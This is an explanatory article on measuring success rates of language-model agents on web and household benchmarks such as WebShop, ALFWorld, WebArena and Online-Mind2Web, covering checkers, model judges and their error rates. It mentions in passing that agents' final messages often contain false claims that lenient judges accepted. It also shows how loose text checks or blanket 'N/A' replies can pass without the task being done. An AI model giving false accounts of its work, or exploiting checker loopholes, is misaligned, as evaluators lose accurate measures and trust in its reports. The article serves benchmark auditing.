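# How success is measured for language-model agents on web and household tasks

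## What is a success rate for a web or household agent?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose a series of actions towards a goal stated in words. Researchers test these agents on simulated and live websites and in simulated homes. The success rate is the share of assigned tasks that an agent completes, such as buying a described product or putting a clean bowl in a cabinet. According to Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, other researchers choose which agent training methods to adopt based on benchmarks of this kind.

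A success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. It is harder to settle what counts as an attempt and who decides whether it succeeded, and both questions are easiest to understand through individual cases.

### A purchase and a kitchen game

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million product listings from Amazon. One instruction is to buy white blackout shades that are easy to install, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The agent sees the instruction and the text of one page at a time: a search page, a list of results, a product page or a page of further product details. It can only type a query on the search page, and on every other page it can only choose one of the buttons shown. Choosing Buy ends the attempt.

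A person took eight actions to complete this task. Their first query spelled out "inches in width" and "inches in height" and led to a product that they opened and abandoned. Their second query, "66 x 66 blackout shades", was closer to how sellers write their listings. They then opened another product, chose the 66-by-66 size and the white cordless version, and pressed Buy. A program compared the purchase with the requirements and returned a reward of 1.0, the maximum. An agent that Yao and colleagues trained took three actions on the same instruction. It searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened a result and bought it without choosing a size or a colour, and received a reward of 0.2.

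WebShop's reward formula gives partial credit, but the success rate counts only a reward of exactly 1 as a success, so the person's attempt scores 1 and the agent's scores 0. Any product that meets all the requirements earns the full reward, even if it isn't the one the instruction's writer was looking at. An agent that never presses Buy earns nothing. Under the shop's rules, buying is the only way to end an attempt, so the tester has to set a step limit to stop an agent that would otherwise browse forever.

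The household counterpart is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which converts household tasks from a 3-D simulator into text games. In the game "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", the opening text lists the room's furniture and appliances, including each numbered cabinet and drawer, but not what they hold. The agent types a command such as "go to cabinet 6", and the game prints what is there or that the cabinet is closed. If a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens".

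Chen and Chen trace one episode of this game. The player goes to cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds a bowl at the last one, takes it, cleans it and places it as the goal requires. This takes ten steps, and the limit is 50. The engine keeps a list of facts about the room, including which objects are clean and where each one is, and counts the game as won once the facts named in the goal are true.

Most language-model agents write a line or two of reasoning before each command. In a transcript from *SEED* (2026), an agent with the goal "clean some ladle and put it in drawer" reasons that ladles are often on dining tables or in cabinets, goes to the dining table and finds one. In a transcript from *ReAct* (2022), an agent looking for a knife searches cabinets and drawers before it reaches the right countertop. Each wrong guess uses up a step. An agent that is still holding a clean bowl at step 50 scores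 0, the same as an agent that never found the bowl.

### The parts of a test

A *task* is one goal given to the agent. An *instance* is one starting state of that task, such as a particular kitchen with a bowl in cabinet 4. If the bowl starts in a drawer instead, that is a second instance of the same task. An *episode* is one attempt at one instance, and it ends when the agent stops or reaches the step limit. A *run* is one pass of an agent over the whole task set. ALFWorld's most widely used test set has 134 games in rooms that do not appear in the training games, so one run is 134 episodes and three runs are 402.

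The *harness* is the software that shows the agent its observations, carries out its actions and records the score. The *checker* is the program that determines, from the final state or the agent's answer, whether the task succeeded. On a live website, the tester usually has no access to the database behind the pages, so a person or a *model judge* replaces the checker. A model judge is a language model that reads the record of an episode and determines whether it succeeded.

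### The formula and its denominator

Let y be 1 for an episode that ends with the task fully completed and 0 for any other episode. For N scheduled episodes,

success rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Recent work still uses this definition. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) reports the percentage of 307 household tasks that each of twelve models completed. The strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, failed nearly a third of them. *Bayesian Language Decision* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on fast decision models, which pick from a list of actions without writing out their reasoning. The best agent completed 108 of the 134 ALFWorld games, a success rate of 80.6%. Such a rate has sampling error because it is estimated from a limited number of episodes.

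"Scheduled" in the definition means that N counts every episode the tester set out to run, including those that ran out of steps or crashed.

A success rate has to include timeouts in the total because they are failures, and in some environments they are nearly the only kind. ALFWorld has no command for giving up, so a game that the agent does not win runs to the step limit. Jev, one of the decision models that Huang and colleagues tested, won 6 of the 134 games when it acted on the current observation alone. The other 128 used up all 50 steps, so its success rate was 4.5%. Excluding the timeouts would have left only the six wins and raised the rate to 100%.

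Whether to count a crash as a failure is more debatable, because a network connection that breaks in the middle of a game may be the fault of the harness or a supplier's server. There are three reasons to count it anyway. First, long episodes send more requests, which gives them more chances to crash, and they tend to be the hard ones, so removing crashes tends to remove hard tasks. Second, two agents rarely crash on the same tasks, so removing crashes leaves their scores based on different sets of tasks. Third, someone has to decide which crashes were the agent's fault, usually after seeing the results. Removing crashes can change the score substantially. If an agent completes 60 of 134 games and crashes in 34, its success rate is 45% over the scheduled games and 60% over the games that ran to an end.

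Huang and colleagues handle crashed episodes well. Of their 4,491 scheduled episodes, 11 broke off because of interface errors, two of them on ALFWorld, and they counted all 11 as failures. They then repeated the ALFWorld comparison on the 132 games that every agent had finished and found the same broad pattern. Because the paper reports the number of crashes, readers can tell that excluding them would barely change the success rates (51 successes are 38.1% of 134 games and 38.3% of 133).

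An average over several environments depends on how much weight each one gets. Huang and colleagues used ALFWorld and three sets of short games, with between 40 and 200 cases each. They report an average success rate of 14.76% for the decision models acting on the current observation alone. This average gives each environment equal weight. Pooling the same episodes instead gives 265 successes in 1,497, or 17.7%. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so a paper should make clear which one it reports.

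### The main environments

Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, four environments supply most of the examples that follow. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four kinds of website and 812 tasks written from 241 templates. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to report that they cannot be done. Online-Mind2Web, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), tests agents on real websites, and its maintainers have promised to replace tasks that stop working as the sites change.

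ALFWorld takes its tasks from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark set in a 3-D simulator. In ALFRED, the agent sees camera images, moves in small steps and must mark an object's pixels to handle it. An episode ends when the agent chooses to stop, or when it exceeds 1,000 steps or ten failed actions. BEHAVIOR-1K, a Stanford-led project, defines 1,000 everyday activities in a simulator with more detailed physics, and its public challenge also awards partial credit through a Q-score.

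| Environment | Tasks | Site or home | Who or what gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 500 test instructions | One simulated shop | Program that compares the purchase with the instruction |
| WebArena | 812 | Self-hosted shop, forum, code-hosting site and store-management site | Program; a language model reads some of the answers |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live websites | Human labellers, or a model judge called WebJudge |
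| ALFRED | 3,062 test instructions | 3-D simulated rooms | Program that checks final object positions and states |
| ALFWorld | 134 unseen games (and 140 in familiar rooms) | Text versions of ALFRED's rooms | Program inside the game engine |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 1,000 defined activities | 3-D simulated homes and other buildings | Program that checks goal conditions in the final state |

For some of these benchmarks, human performance is a more natural reference point than 100%. The best crowd workers Yao and colleagues recruited completed 59.6% of WebShop's test instructions, which the paper attributes partly to a lack of patience and consistency. Computer science students completed 78% of a sample of WebArena tasks, and half of their failures came from misread requests, incomplete answers or half-finished work. People reached 91% on a sample of ALFRED's instructions. An agent with a 60% success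 rate therefore matches the best crowd workers on WebShop but is far below human performance on ALFRED.

### Task validity and outcome validity

People read a success rate as evidence that an agent can do something, such as shop or find its way around a kitchen. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that must hold for this reading to be valid.

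*Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. A task is invalid if a shortcut lets an agent solve it without that ability, or if the task is broken so that an agent with the ability can't solve it.

An evaluation has *outcome validity* if its checker or judge scores an episode as a success when, and only when, the agent completed the task. A *false positive* is a failed episode scored as a success, and a *false negative* is a successful episode scored as a failure.

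The ten-step bowl game is an example of task validity failing. Its player was a short script by Chen and Chen, not a language model. The script visits furniture in a fixed order, based on how often each kind of furniture held bowls in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether a bowl is there, and once it finds one it runs a ready-made sequence of commands. With a similar search order for each type of object, the script wins all 134 unseen games. The wins are genuine, since the bowl does end up clean and in a cabinet, and a stricter checker would still count them all. But researchers have read high ALFWorld scores as evidence that an agent watches the effects of its actions and adjusts to them, which the script does not do. How much this matters depends on the claim, since the score still measures whether an agent can finish these particular games.

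Outcome validity fails on some WebArena questions because the checker accepts any reply that contains the expected text. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. An agent that replied with the details of every customer in the shop would pass without answering the question. Zhu and colleagues list this weakness among the faults that benchmark designers should test for, and they found that various problems in WebArena's text matching inflate agents' measured performance by 5.2%.

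## How does a program decide that a task on a simulated website succeeded?

The customer-lookup fault comes from just one of WebArena's checks. The benchmark needs several because some tasks ask for a text answer to a question, while others ask the agent to open a certain page or to create or change something on a site. Testers run WebArena's sites on their own machines, so a program can read the pages and databases after the agent stops. Zhou and colleagues wrote a reference answer or a short checking program for each of the 812 tasks.

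These checks test only the result, so the agent can reach it through any sequence of actions. Many earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a recorded sequence, so an agent that reached the right result through a different menu could fail.

### Checking a reply

For each question, two annotators worked out the answer, and a third settled any disagreement. A program compares the agent's reply with this reference answer, using one of three functions:

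- `exact_match` gives 1 only if the reply is identical to the reference. WebArena uses it to check which customer has cancelled the most orders, where the reference is "Samantha Jones".
- `must_include` gives 1 if the reply contains the reference text anywhere. Some tasks list several required texts, and the reply must then contain all of them.
- `fuzzy_match` sends the question, the reference and the reply to a language model (GPT-4 in the original release), with instructions to grade the reply as a teacher would grade a student's. The model returns "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" gives 1.

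One task is to compare the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh. The reference is "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". WebArena checks this task with `fuzzy_match`, and the table shows why by giving the results of all three functions on some possible replies. Here, `exact_match` compares the reply with the whole reference, `must_include` searches for the two times, and the model behind `fuzzy_match` is assumed to grade correctly.

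| Reply | Is it right? | `exact_match` | `must_include` | `fuzzy_match` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walking: 2h58min, driving: 21min | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 hours 58 minutes on foot, 21 minutes by car | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| walking: 21min, driving: 2h58min | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| walking: 2h58min, driving: 121min | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The reply in ordinary words is correct but fails both text comparisons, because "2 hours 58 minutes" does not contain "2h58min". `must_include` also accepts some wrong replies. A reply with the two times swapped passes because both strings are present, and a reply that gives the driving time as "121min" passes because it contains "21min".

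`fuzzy_match` relies on GPT-4 to grade answers. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 39. In 49 of the 82 tasks that need the function, the answer is a date or a length of time, so GPT-4 only has to recognise the same value in another format. It made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of this kind. The other 33 tasks can require more interpretation, and the evidence that GPT-4 grades them correctly comes mainly from the 40 hand-checked judgements.

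Most text checks in WebArena use the looser method, `must_include`. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent and the difficulty of scoring it on WebArena, counts 176 tasks that use `must_include` and 45 that use `exact_match`.

### Checking a page or a change

For some navigation tasks, the program checks only the address of the page where the agent stopped. One task asks the agent to open the merge requests (proposals to add changes to a project's code) assigned to the user on WebArena's copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site. The program compares the agent's final address with the address of the list filtered by the user's name. The two must be identical, so an agent that opened the same list with a sorting option in the address would fail.

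If the task changes something, the program has to find the relevant content before it can test it. Zhou and colleagues call the part that finds it a *locator*. A locator can be a database query, a request to the site's programming interface or a line of JavaScript that picks out one element of a page. Suppose the task is to post a question on the forum about whether the user needs a car in New York. When the agent stops, the program:

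1. gets the address of the latest post from the final state;
2. opens that address and extracts the text of the post;
3. tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc", the label of the New York forum;
4. tests whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

The episode succeeds if both tests pass. An agent that posts "Do I need a car in NYC?" in the New York forum passes, and so does one that posts "Nobody needs a car in NYC" there, although it hasn't asked anything. An agent that posts "Is a car necessary in New York City?" fails, even though this is a reasonable version of the question. The program checks nothing else on the site, so an agent that also deleted one of the user's other posts would still pass.

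The check also relies on the site starting each episode in its original condition. If the tester doesn't restore the forum, the latest post could be from an earlier agent, and an agent that does nothing might pass. Zhou and colleagues supply each site as a container, a packaged copy that testers can delete and restart in its original state in a few seconds to a minute. Even so, *Surfer 2* lists leftover changes from earlier runs as one reason WebArena results are hard to reproduce.

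Other errors start with the instruction or the reference answer. One instruction is "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating". If two chairs tie and the checker has the address of only one, an agent that opens the other will fail despite doing what the user asked. The Surfer 2 team reviewed the tasks by hand and corrected 71 with wrong labels, or 8.7% of the benchmark. If each of those errors made a correct result fail, a perfect agent would score only 91.3% under the original labels.

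### Tasks that cannot be done

One of WebArena's impossible tasks asks for the contact number of a shop that doesn't provide one. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and the agent passes if it gives an equivalent reply.

The success rates in Zhou and colleagues' paper imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible. An agent that replied "N/A" to everything would score about 4.4% without opening a page. That is close to the 5.05% achieved in 2023 by the lowest-scoring model in the paper, Google's text-bison-001. The check can't distinguish an agent that searched the site and found no number from one that gave up after a wrong click.

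Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without a sentence in the prompt telling it to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With the sentence, GPT-4 correctly identified 28 of the 36 impossible tasks but also labelled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, and its overall success rate was 11.70%. Without the sentence, it identified only 16 of the impossible tasks but completed 34 more of the feasible ones, which raised its success rate to 14.41%, the paper's headline result.

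### How often the checkers are wrong

It is easy to invent replies that fool a text comparison. Finding out how often real agents produce them requires people to review recorded episodes. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 episodes from agents built on four language models. The episodes came from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Experts reviewed the episodes, and the paper compares their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own checkers, using two measures:

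precision = real successes that the checker passed / all episodes that the checker passed

recall = real successes that the checker passed / all real successes

The checkers had a precision of 83.8%, so about one pass in six was a false positive. Their recall was 55.9%, so they marked as failures 44% of the episodes that the experts considered successful. Precision was 79.0% on WebArena alone.

If the experts find 100 successes, the checkers pass 56 of them and, at a precision of 83.8%, also pass about 11 failures. The checkers therefore report about 67 successes, two-thirds of the experts' count. Because the checkers miss about four successes for every failure they pass, Lù and colleagues conclude that they tend to underreport success.

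Strict matching causes some of these misses. One agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the checker failed it because the reply had to match the park's name exactly. The errors also affect some agents more than others, so expert review and the checkers sometimes produce different rankings.

A more recent audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), also found many missed successes. It tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups, and reviewers then checked every episode that the original checker had failed. They relied on the state of the site and on screenshots, and gave the agent's own notes the least weight. In one episode, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers left it as a failure. They changed 47 failures to successes, between 9 and 14 per set-up, which raised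 the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

The corrections also changed one comparison. Before the review, GPT-5.5 with an added memory module passed 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and 43 when it had 25, so the extra steps seemed to make it worse. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Some of the 43 passes may have been false. If the 79% precision that Lù and colleagues measured on WebArena applied here, about nine of them would be, and the corrected count would be 48 instead of 57. *cotomi Act* (2026) reviewed passes as well as failures. It found both kinds of error in WebArena's automatic scores, and three annotators then verified every verdict on a subset of 179 tasks.

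These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that WebArena's text matching inflates scores. Loose matching lets wrong replies through, but in the episodes Lù and colleagues collected, missed successes outnumbered wrongly accepted replies.

### The WebArena Verified audit

El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks in *WebArena Verified*. They kept the original sites, clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty checks and replaced substring matching. ServiceNow publicly released the software and the corrected tasks as *WebArena-Verified* (2026).

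Agents now have to give their final answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with fields for the type of work (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), the outcome, any data retrieved and error details. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to the release, works through a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The example agent returns five pairs of months and counts, with the months written as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The program converts each month to its full name in lower case and each count to a number before comparing the result with the reference, so "Jan" matches "January". It would reject a count of 112 if the reference were 12, whereas a substring search for "12" would accept it. The release has similar rules for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates, so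 it doesn't need a language model to compare them.

The outcome field replaces the general "N/A" reply with specific status codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an agent that gives the same reply for every task can no longer pass all the impossible ones. The field for the type of work addresses another false positive. When a task asks for data, a check of the address alone passes an agent that opens the right page but reads nothing from it. The new check fails the agent if it reports that it only navigated.

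For tasks that change something, El hattami and colleagues check the state of the site's backend (its server and stored data). The released software uses a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site as evidence. The recording lists every request, including its address, whether it fetched or submitted data, and the server's response. Testers can score a recorded episode later without running the sites, and rescore it if someone corrects a reference answer. This method also avoids using locators to find page elements, which can stop working when a page's layout changes.

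The new version reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues evaluated. That figure covers only one type of error, so the agent's success rate didn't necessarily rise by 11 points. Fixing false negatives raises a score and fixing false positives lowers it, so the net effect depends on which mistakes a particular agent tends to make.

The release also includes a Hard subset of 258 tasks for cheaper testing. In the 2025 paper, this subset has only 137 tasks and cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%. With 258 tasks, the saving is about 68% if every task costs the same. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so reports of Hard scores should include the number of tasks.

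Later benchmarks tighten text checks in other ways. *TimeWarp* (2026) keeps functions similar to WebArena's but adds separate comparisons for numbers and lists, and a function that checks for text the reply must not contain. Such a function could catch an agent that lists every customer in the shop. TimeWarp's software also reports an error when a checker breaks, rather than recording a failure by the agent.

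### What strict checking costs

Under WebArena Verified, an agent can find the right order counts and still fail because it wrote invalid JSON or chose the wrong label for its work. ServiceNow argues that modern language models rarely struggle to write valid JSON, which is plausible for the strongest models, but format errors still occur. In Gan and colleagues' highest-scoring set-up, invalid action formats were the main cause of 9 of GPT-5.5's 102 failures. In another of their examples, the agent worked out a driving time by its fourth step but then produced several invalid final actions.

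Whether a correct but badly formatted answer should count as a failure depends on who will use it. The answer is useless if another program has to read it, but a person who only wants to know the driving time would not care about the format. Requiring a strict format means the score measures both finding the answer and formatting it, and weaker models are likely to lose more points as a result.

Checking the traffic has a different drawback, because it depends on the agent working through a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that can create a forum post without sending the browser request that WebArena Verified checks for. The new check would miss the post even though it exists. It can therefore fail an agent like Baya for reaching the right result by an unexpected route, which is the problem that Zhou and colleagues set out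 to avoid. For this reason, Baya's researchers combined the new instructions with the older checks of replies and site content. They also left out all 31 tasks that involve more than one site.

### Current scores

Steel.dev, a company that maintains a public leaderboard, ranks WebTactix first on the original WebArena, with a success rate of 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks that the WebTactix project marked "N/A". Over all 812 tasks, its 594 successes give a rate of 73.2%, which reduces its lead over the next agent, OpAgent (71.6%), from 2.7 points to 1.6. ColorBrowserAgent is third with 71.2%.

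GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena Verified and the earlier GPT-5.2 scored 65.4%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. *WebArena-Pro* is a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some of its tasks require the agent to understand audio or video. It isolates each task so that one task's changes don't affect the next. The paper's best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks with a limit of 50 steps. No open-source model exceeded 27.7%.

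| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4 | 14.41% | 2023 |
| WebArena, sample of tasks | Computer science students | 78.24% | 2023 |
| WebArena | WebTactix with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.2% | February 2026 |
| WebArena Verified | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | March 2026 |
| WebArena-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.0% | May 2026 |

The top three agents in Steel.dev's WebArena table use models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The 73.2% and 67.3% come from different agents under different instructions and checks, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the audit changed scores. The comparison with people is also rough, because the students attempted one task from each of 170 templates, while WebTactix's score covers the whole benchmark, in which some templates supply more tasks than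 others.

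## How is success judged on live websites?

WebArena's checkers work because the tester runs the sites. On a live website, the tester usually can't read the database, restore the site between episodes or stop its owner from changing the pages. A person or a model therefore judges success from a record of the episode, usually the agent's actions and a screenshot for each step.

One Online-Mind2Web task, quoted by Steel.dev, is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Nobody can list the right jobs in advance, because employers keep adding and removing them. A rule that checks the final page's URL would stop working when the site changed its URLs. But someone looking at the screenshots can see whether the agent selected the right county, type of work and salary.

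Tasks on live sites also expire. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection of tasks on real sites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites another project's finding that 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. The 47% figure covers a longer period and includes tasks that an agent could still complete by a different route. A judge can still assess an agent that takes a new route, but the task is unusable if the site has removed a feature it needs.

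### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Human labelling is slow. Six agents attempting 300 tasks produce 1,800 episodes, and Xue and colleagues had at least two people label each one. They built WebJudge so that other researchers could avoid most of this work. It uses a language model in three steps:

1. **Key requirements.** The model lists the requirements stated in the task. For the job search, these are full-time work, the legal field, San Diego County and a minimum of $4,000 a month. Its instructions forbid it to add requirements of its own.
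2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The judging instructions are strict about filters. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the episode fails, even though every item shown costs less than $50. Typing all the requirements into a search box also fails, because the results may not meet them. An agent that applies the right filters and finds nothing can still pass. Some of these rules are debatable, since a user who wanted only one suitable job might not care how the agent found it.

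WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final message, because some agents don't write one and Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contain false statements. WebJudge may therefore pass an agent that opens the right page but tells the user the wrong price.

An older method, Autonomous Evaluation, gives the model the actions but only the final screenshot. In the job search, the final page might be a single advertisement, which wouldn't show whether the agent had set the salary filter. The evaluator that comes with WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark, supplies all the screenshots and the agent's final message. This can overload the model on long episodes and expose it to the agent's false statements. Xue and colleagues measured how often each method agreed with the human labels, averaged over the agents:

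| Method | What the model sees | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot and actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | All screenshots and final message | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The choice of screenshots matters more in long episodes. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in 2025, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. With o4-mini as the model, Autonomous Evaluation agreed with people on 73.3% of Operator's episodes, while WebJudge agreed with them on 83.7%.

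WebJudge needs a model call for every screenshot, which makes episodes with many screenshots expensive to judge. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots. Judging an episode then needs only two calls to the larger model, and average agreement with human judgments was 87.0%.

### What the human labels changed

Before this study, published in April 2025, developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues' human labels gave a very different picture on Online-Mind2Web:

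| Agent | Human labels | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Browser Use, an open-source agent whose developers had reported about 90% on WebVoyager, completed 30.0% of these tasks. SeeAct, a research agent from early 2024, did slightly better. Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 clearly outperformed SeeAct.

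Harder tasks explain part of the drop. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager also covers just 15 websites, compared with 136 in Online-Mind2Web.

Judging errors explain another part of the fall from about 90% to 30%, because WebVoyager's evaluator often accepted false claims in agents' final messages. The study doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, so the fall isn't an estimate of judge error. The fall does show that a high WebVoyager score was poor evidence that an agent could handle live websites in general.

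### How often model judges are wrong

Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges on AgentRewardBench, their collection of expert-labeled episodes. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the episodes it marked as successful were failures. No judge was best on all five benchmarks in the collection.

WebJudge did better on the same episodes, with a precision of 73.7% using GPT-4o and 82.0% using o4-mini. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports a recall of 71.2% for the GPT-4o version, compared with 56% for the benchmarks' own checking programs. The GPT-4o version therefore recognised more of the real successes than those programs did, but it also marked more failures as successes.

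Higher precision didn't make the success rates more accurate. With o4-mini, WebJudge rejected so many real successes that its success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points with GPT-4o.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured both kinds of error on human-labelled episodes from one small agent, Fara-7B. They used 140 episodes on the WebTailBench benchmark and 106 on Online-Mind2Web. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge passed, and the false-negative rate is the share of real successes that it failed.

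| Judge | WebTailBench: false positives | WebTailBench: false negatives | Online-Mind2Web: false positives | Online-Mind2Web: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the episode, and then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also checks for harmful side effects, such as an item in the basket that the user didn't ask for. It made few false positives but missed nearly a third of the real successes. Giving WebJudge a newer model made it stricter, so it made fewer false positives but missed more real successes.

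*WebRetriever* (2026) presents a judge that also reads the requests that web pages send, much as WebArena Verified does on simulated sites. These requests can show whether a filter took effect. The judge agreed with people on 97.0% of three agents' Online-Mind2Web episodes, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. But the new judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the requests.

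Human labels contain errors too. Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and the annotators then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably missed a mistake in a long series of screenshots, but others may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation.

### What judge error does to a score

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate. Let *s*, the judge's sensitivity, be the share of real successes that it passes, which is the same as recall. Let *f* be its false-positive rate. The episodes that pass are a fraction *s* of the successes and a fraction *f* of the failures, so

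observed rate = s p + f (1 − p)

Suppose a judge marks 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs as successes (s = 0.9, f = 0.1). An agent with a true success rate of 30% gets an observed rate of 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34, or 34%. An agent with a true rate of 90% gets 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82, or 82%. The judge raises the weak agent's score and lowers the strong one's, and its errors cancel out only when the true rate is 50%.

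The difference between the two agents also shrinks, from 60 points to 48. In general, the expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.8 here. Even a perfect agent has an expected score of only *s*, or 90%.

If *s* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For the weak agent, (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back 0.30. The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning *s* is greater than *f*. It also needs values of *s* and *f* that apply to the episodes being scored, and these are hard to obtain.

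The corrected success rate can depend a lot on *s* and *f*. Rosset and colleagues report both values for WebJudge with o4-mini, judging the same agent on two benchmarks. On WebTailBench, *s* was 0.67 and *f* was 0.22, so an observed rate of 50% would be corrected to 62%. On Online-Mind2Web, *s* was 0.88 and *f* was 0.40, so the same observed rate would be corrected to 21%.

Correcting the pass rate with error rates from the same benchmark can also give an impossible result. When Rosset and colleagues scored Fara-7B on 298 of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, WebJudge passed 32.2% of the episodes. With a false-positive rate of 40%, it should have passed about 40% even if the agent had failed every task. The corrected success rate is −16%, so the 106 labelled episodes can't have been typical of the larger set.

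The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by *s* − *f*. When that difference is 0.45, as on WebTailBench, an uncertainty of 3 points in the observed rate becomes nearly 7 points in the corrected one. Uncertainty about *s* and *f* adds to the error. The correction estimates only the overall rate, so it can't identify which episodes the judge got wrong.

### Agreement and bias

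Papers usually report a judge's agreement rate, the share of episodes on which it gives the same verdict as people. This rate doesn't show whether the judge makes scores too high or too low. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *StructAgent* to tell. They used a judge modelled on WebJudge, with Qwen3.5-27B as its language model, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 150 episodes.

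The judge agreed with the human labels in 129 of 150 cases, or 86.0%. Its 21 errors were 7 false positives and 14 false negatives, so it reported seven fewer successes than the human labels, and its success rate was 4.7 points too low. The same level of agreement could have produced a larger or smaller gap. If all 21 errors had been false negatives, the rate would have been 14 points too low. With 10 false positives and 11 false negatives, it would have been less than a point too low.

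Wu and colleagues report 4.7% false positives and 9.3% false negatives, but these are shares of all 150 episodes. The correction formula uses false positives as a share of real failures and false negatives as a share of real successes. If 80 of the episodes were real successes, for example, *s* would be 66/80, or 82.5%, and *f* would be 7/70, or 10%.

Using the same judge for every agent makes a comparison fairer, but the judge's bias cancels out only if it affects the agents equally. In Xue and colleagues' study, WebJudge with GPT-4o overestimated Browser Use's success rate by 10.1 points relative to human judgments and Claude Computer Use 3.7's by only 3.4, even though it agreed with people more often on Browser Use (81.4%) than on Claude (79.1%). With o4-mini, WebJudge underestimated Claude's rate by 9.0 points and Operator's by 3.0, which widened Operator's lead over Claude from 5 points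 to 11.

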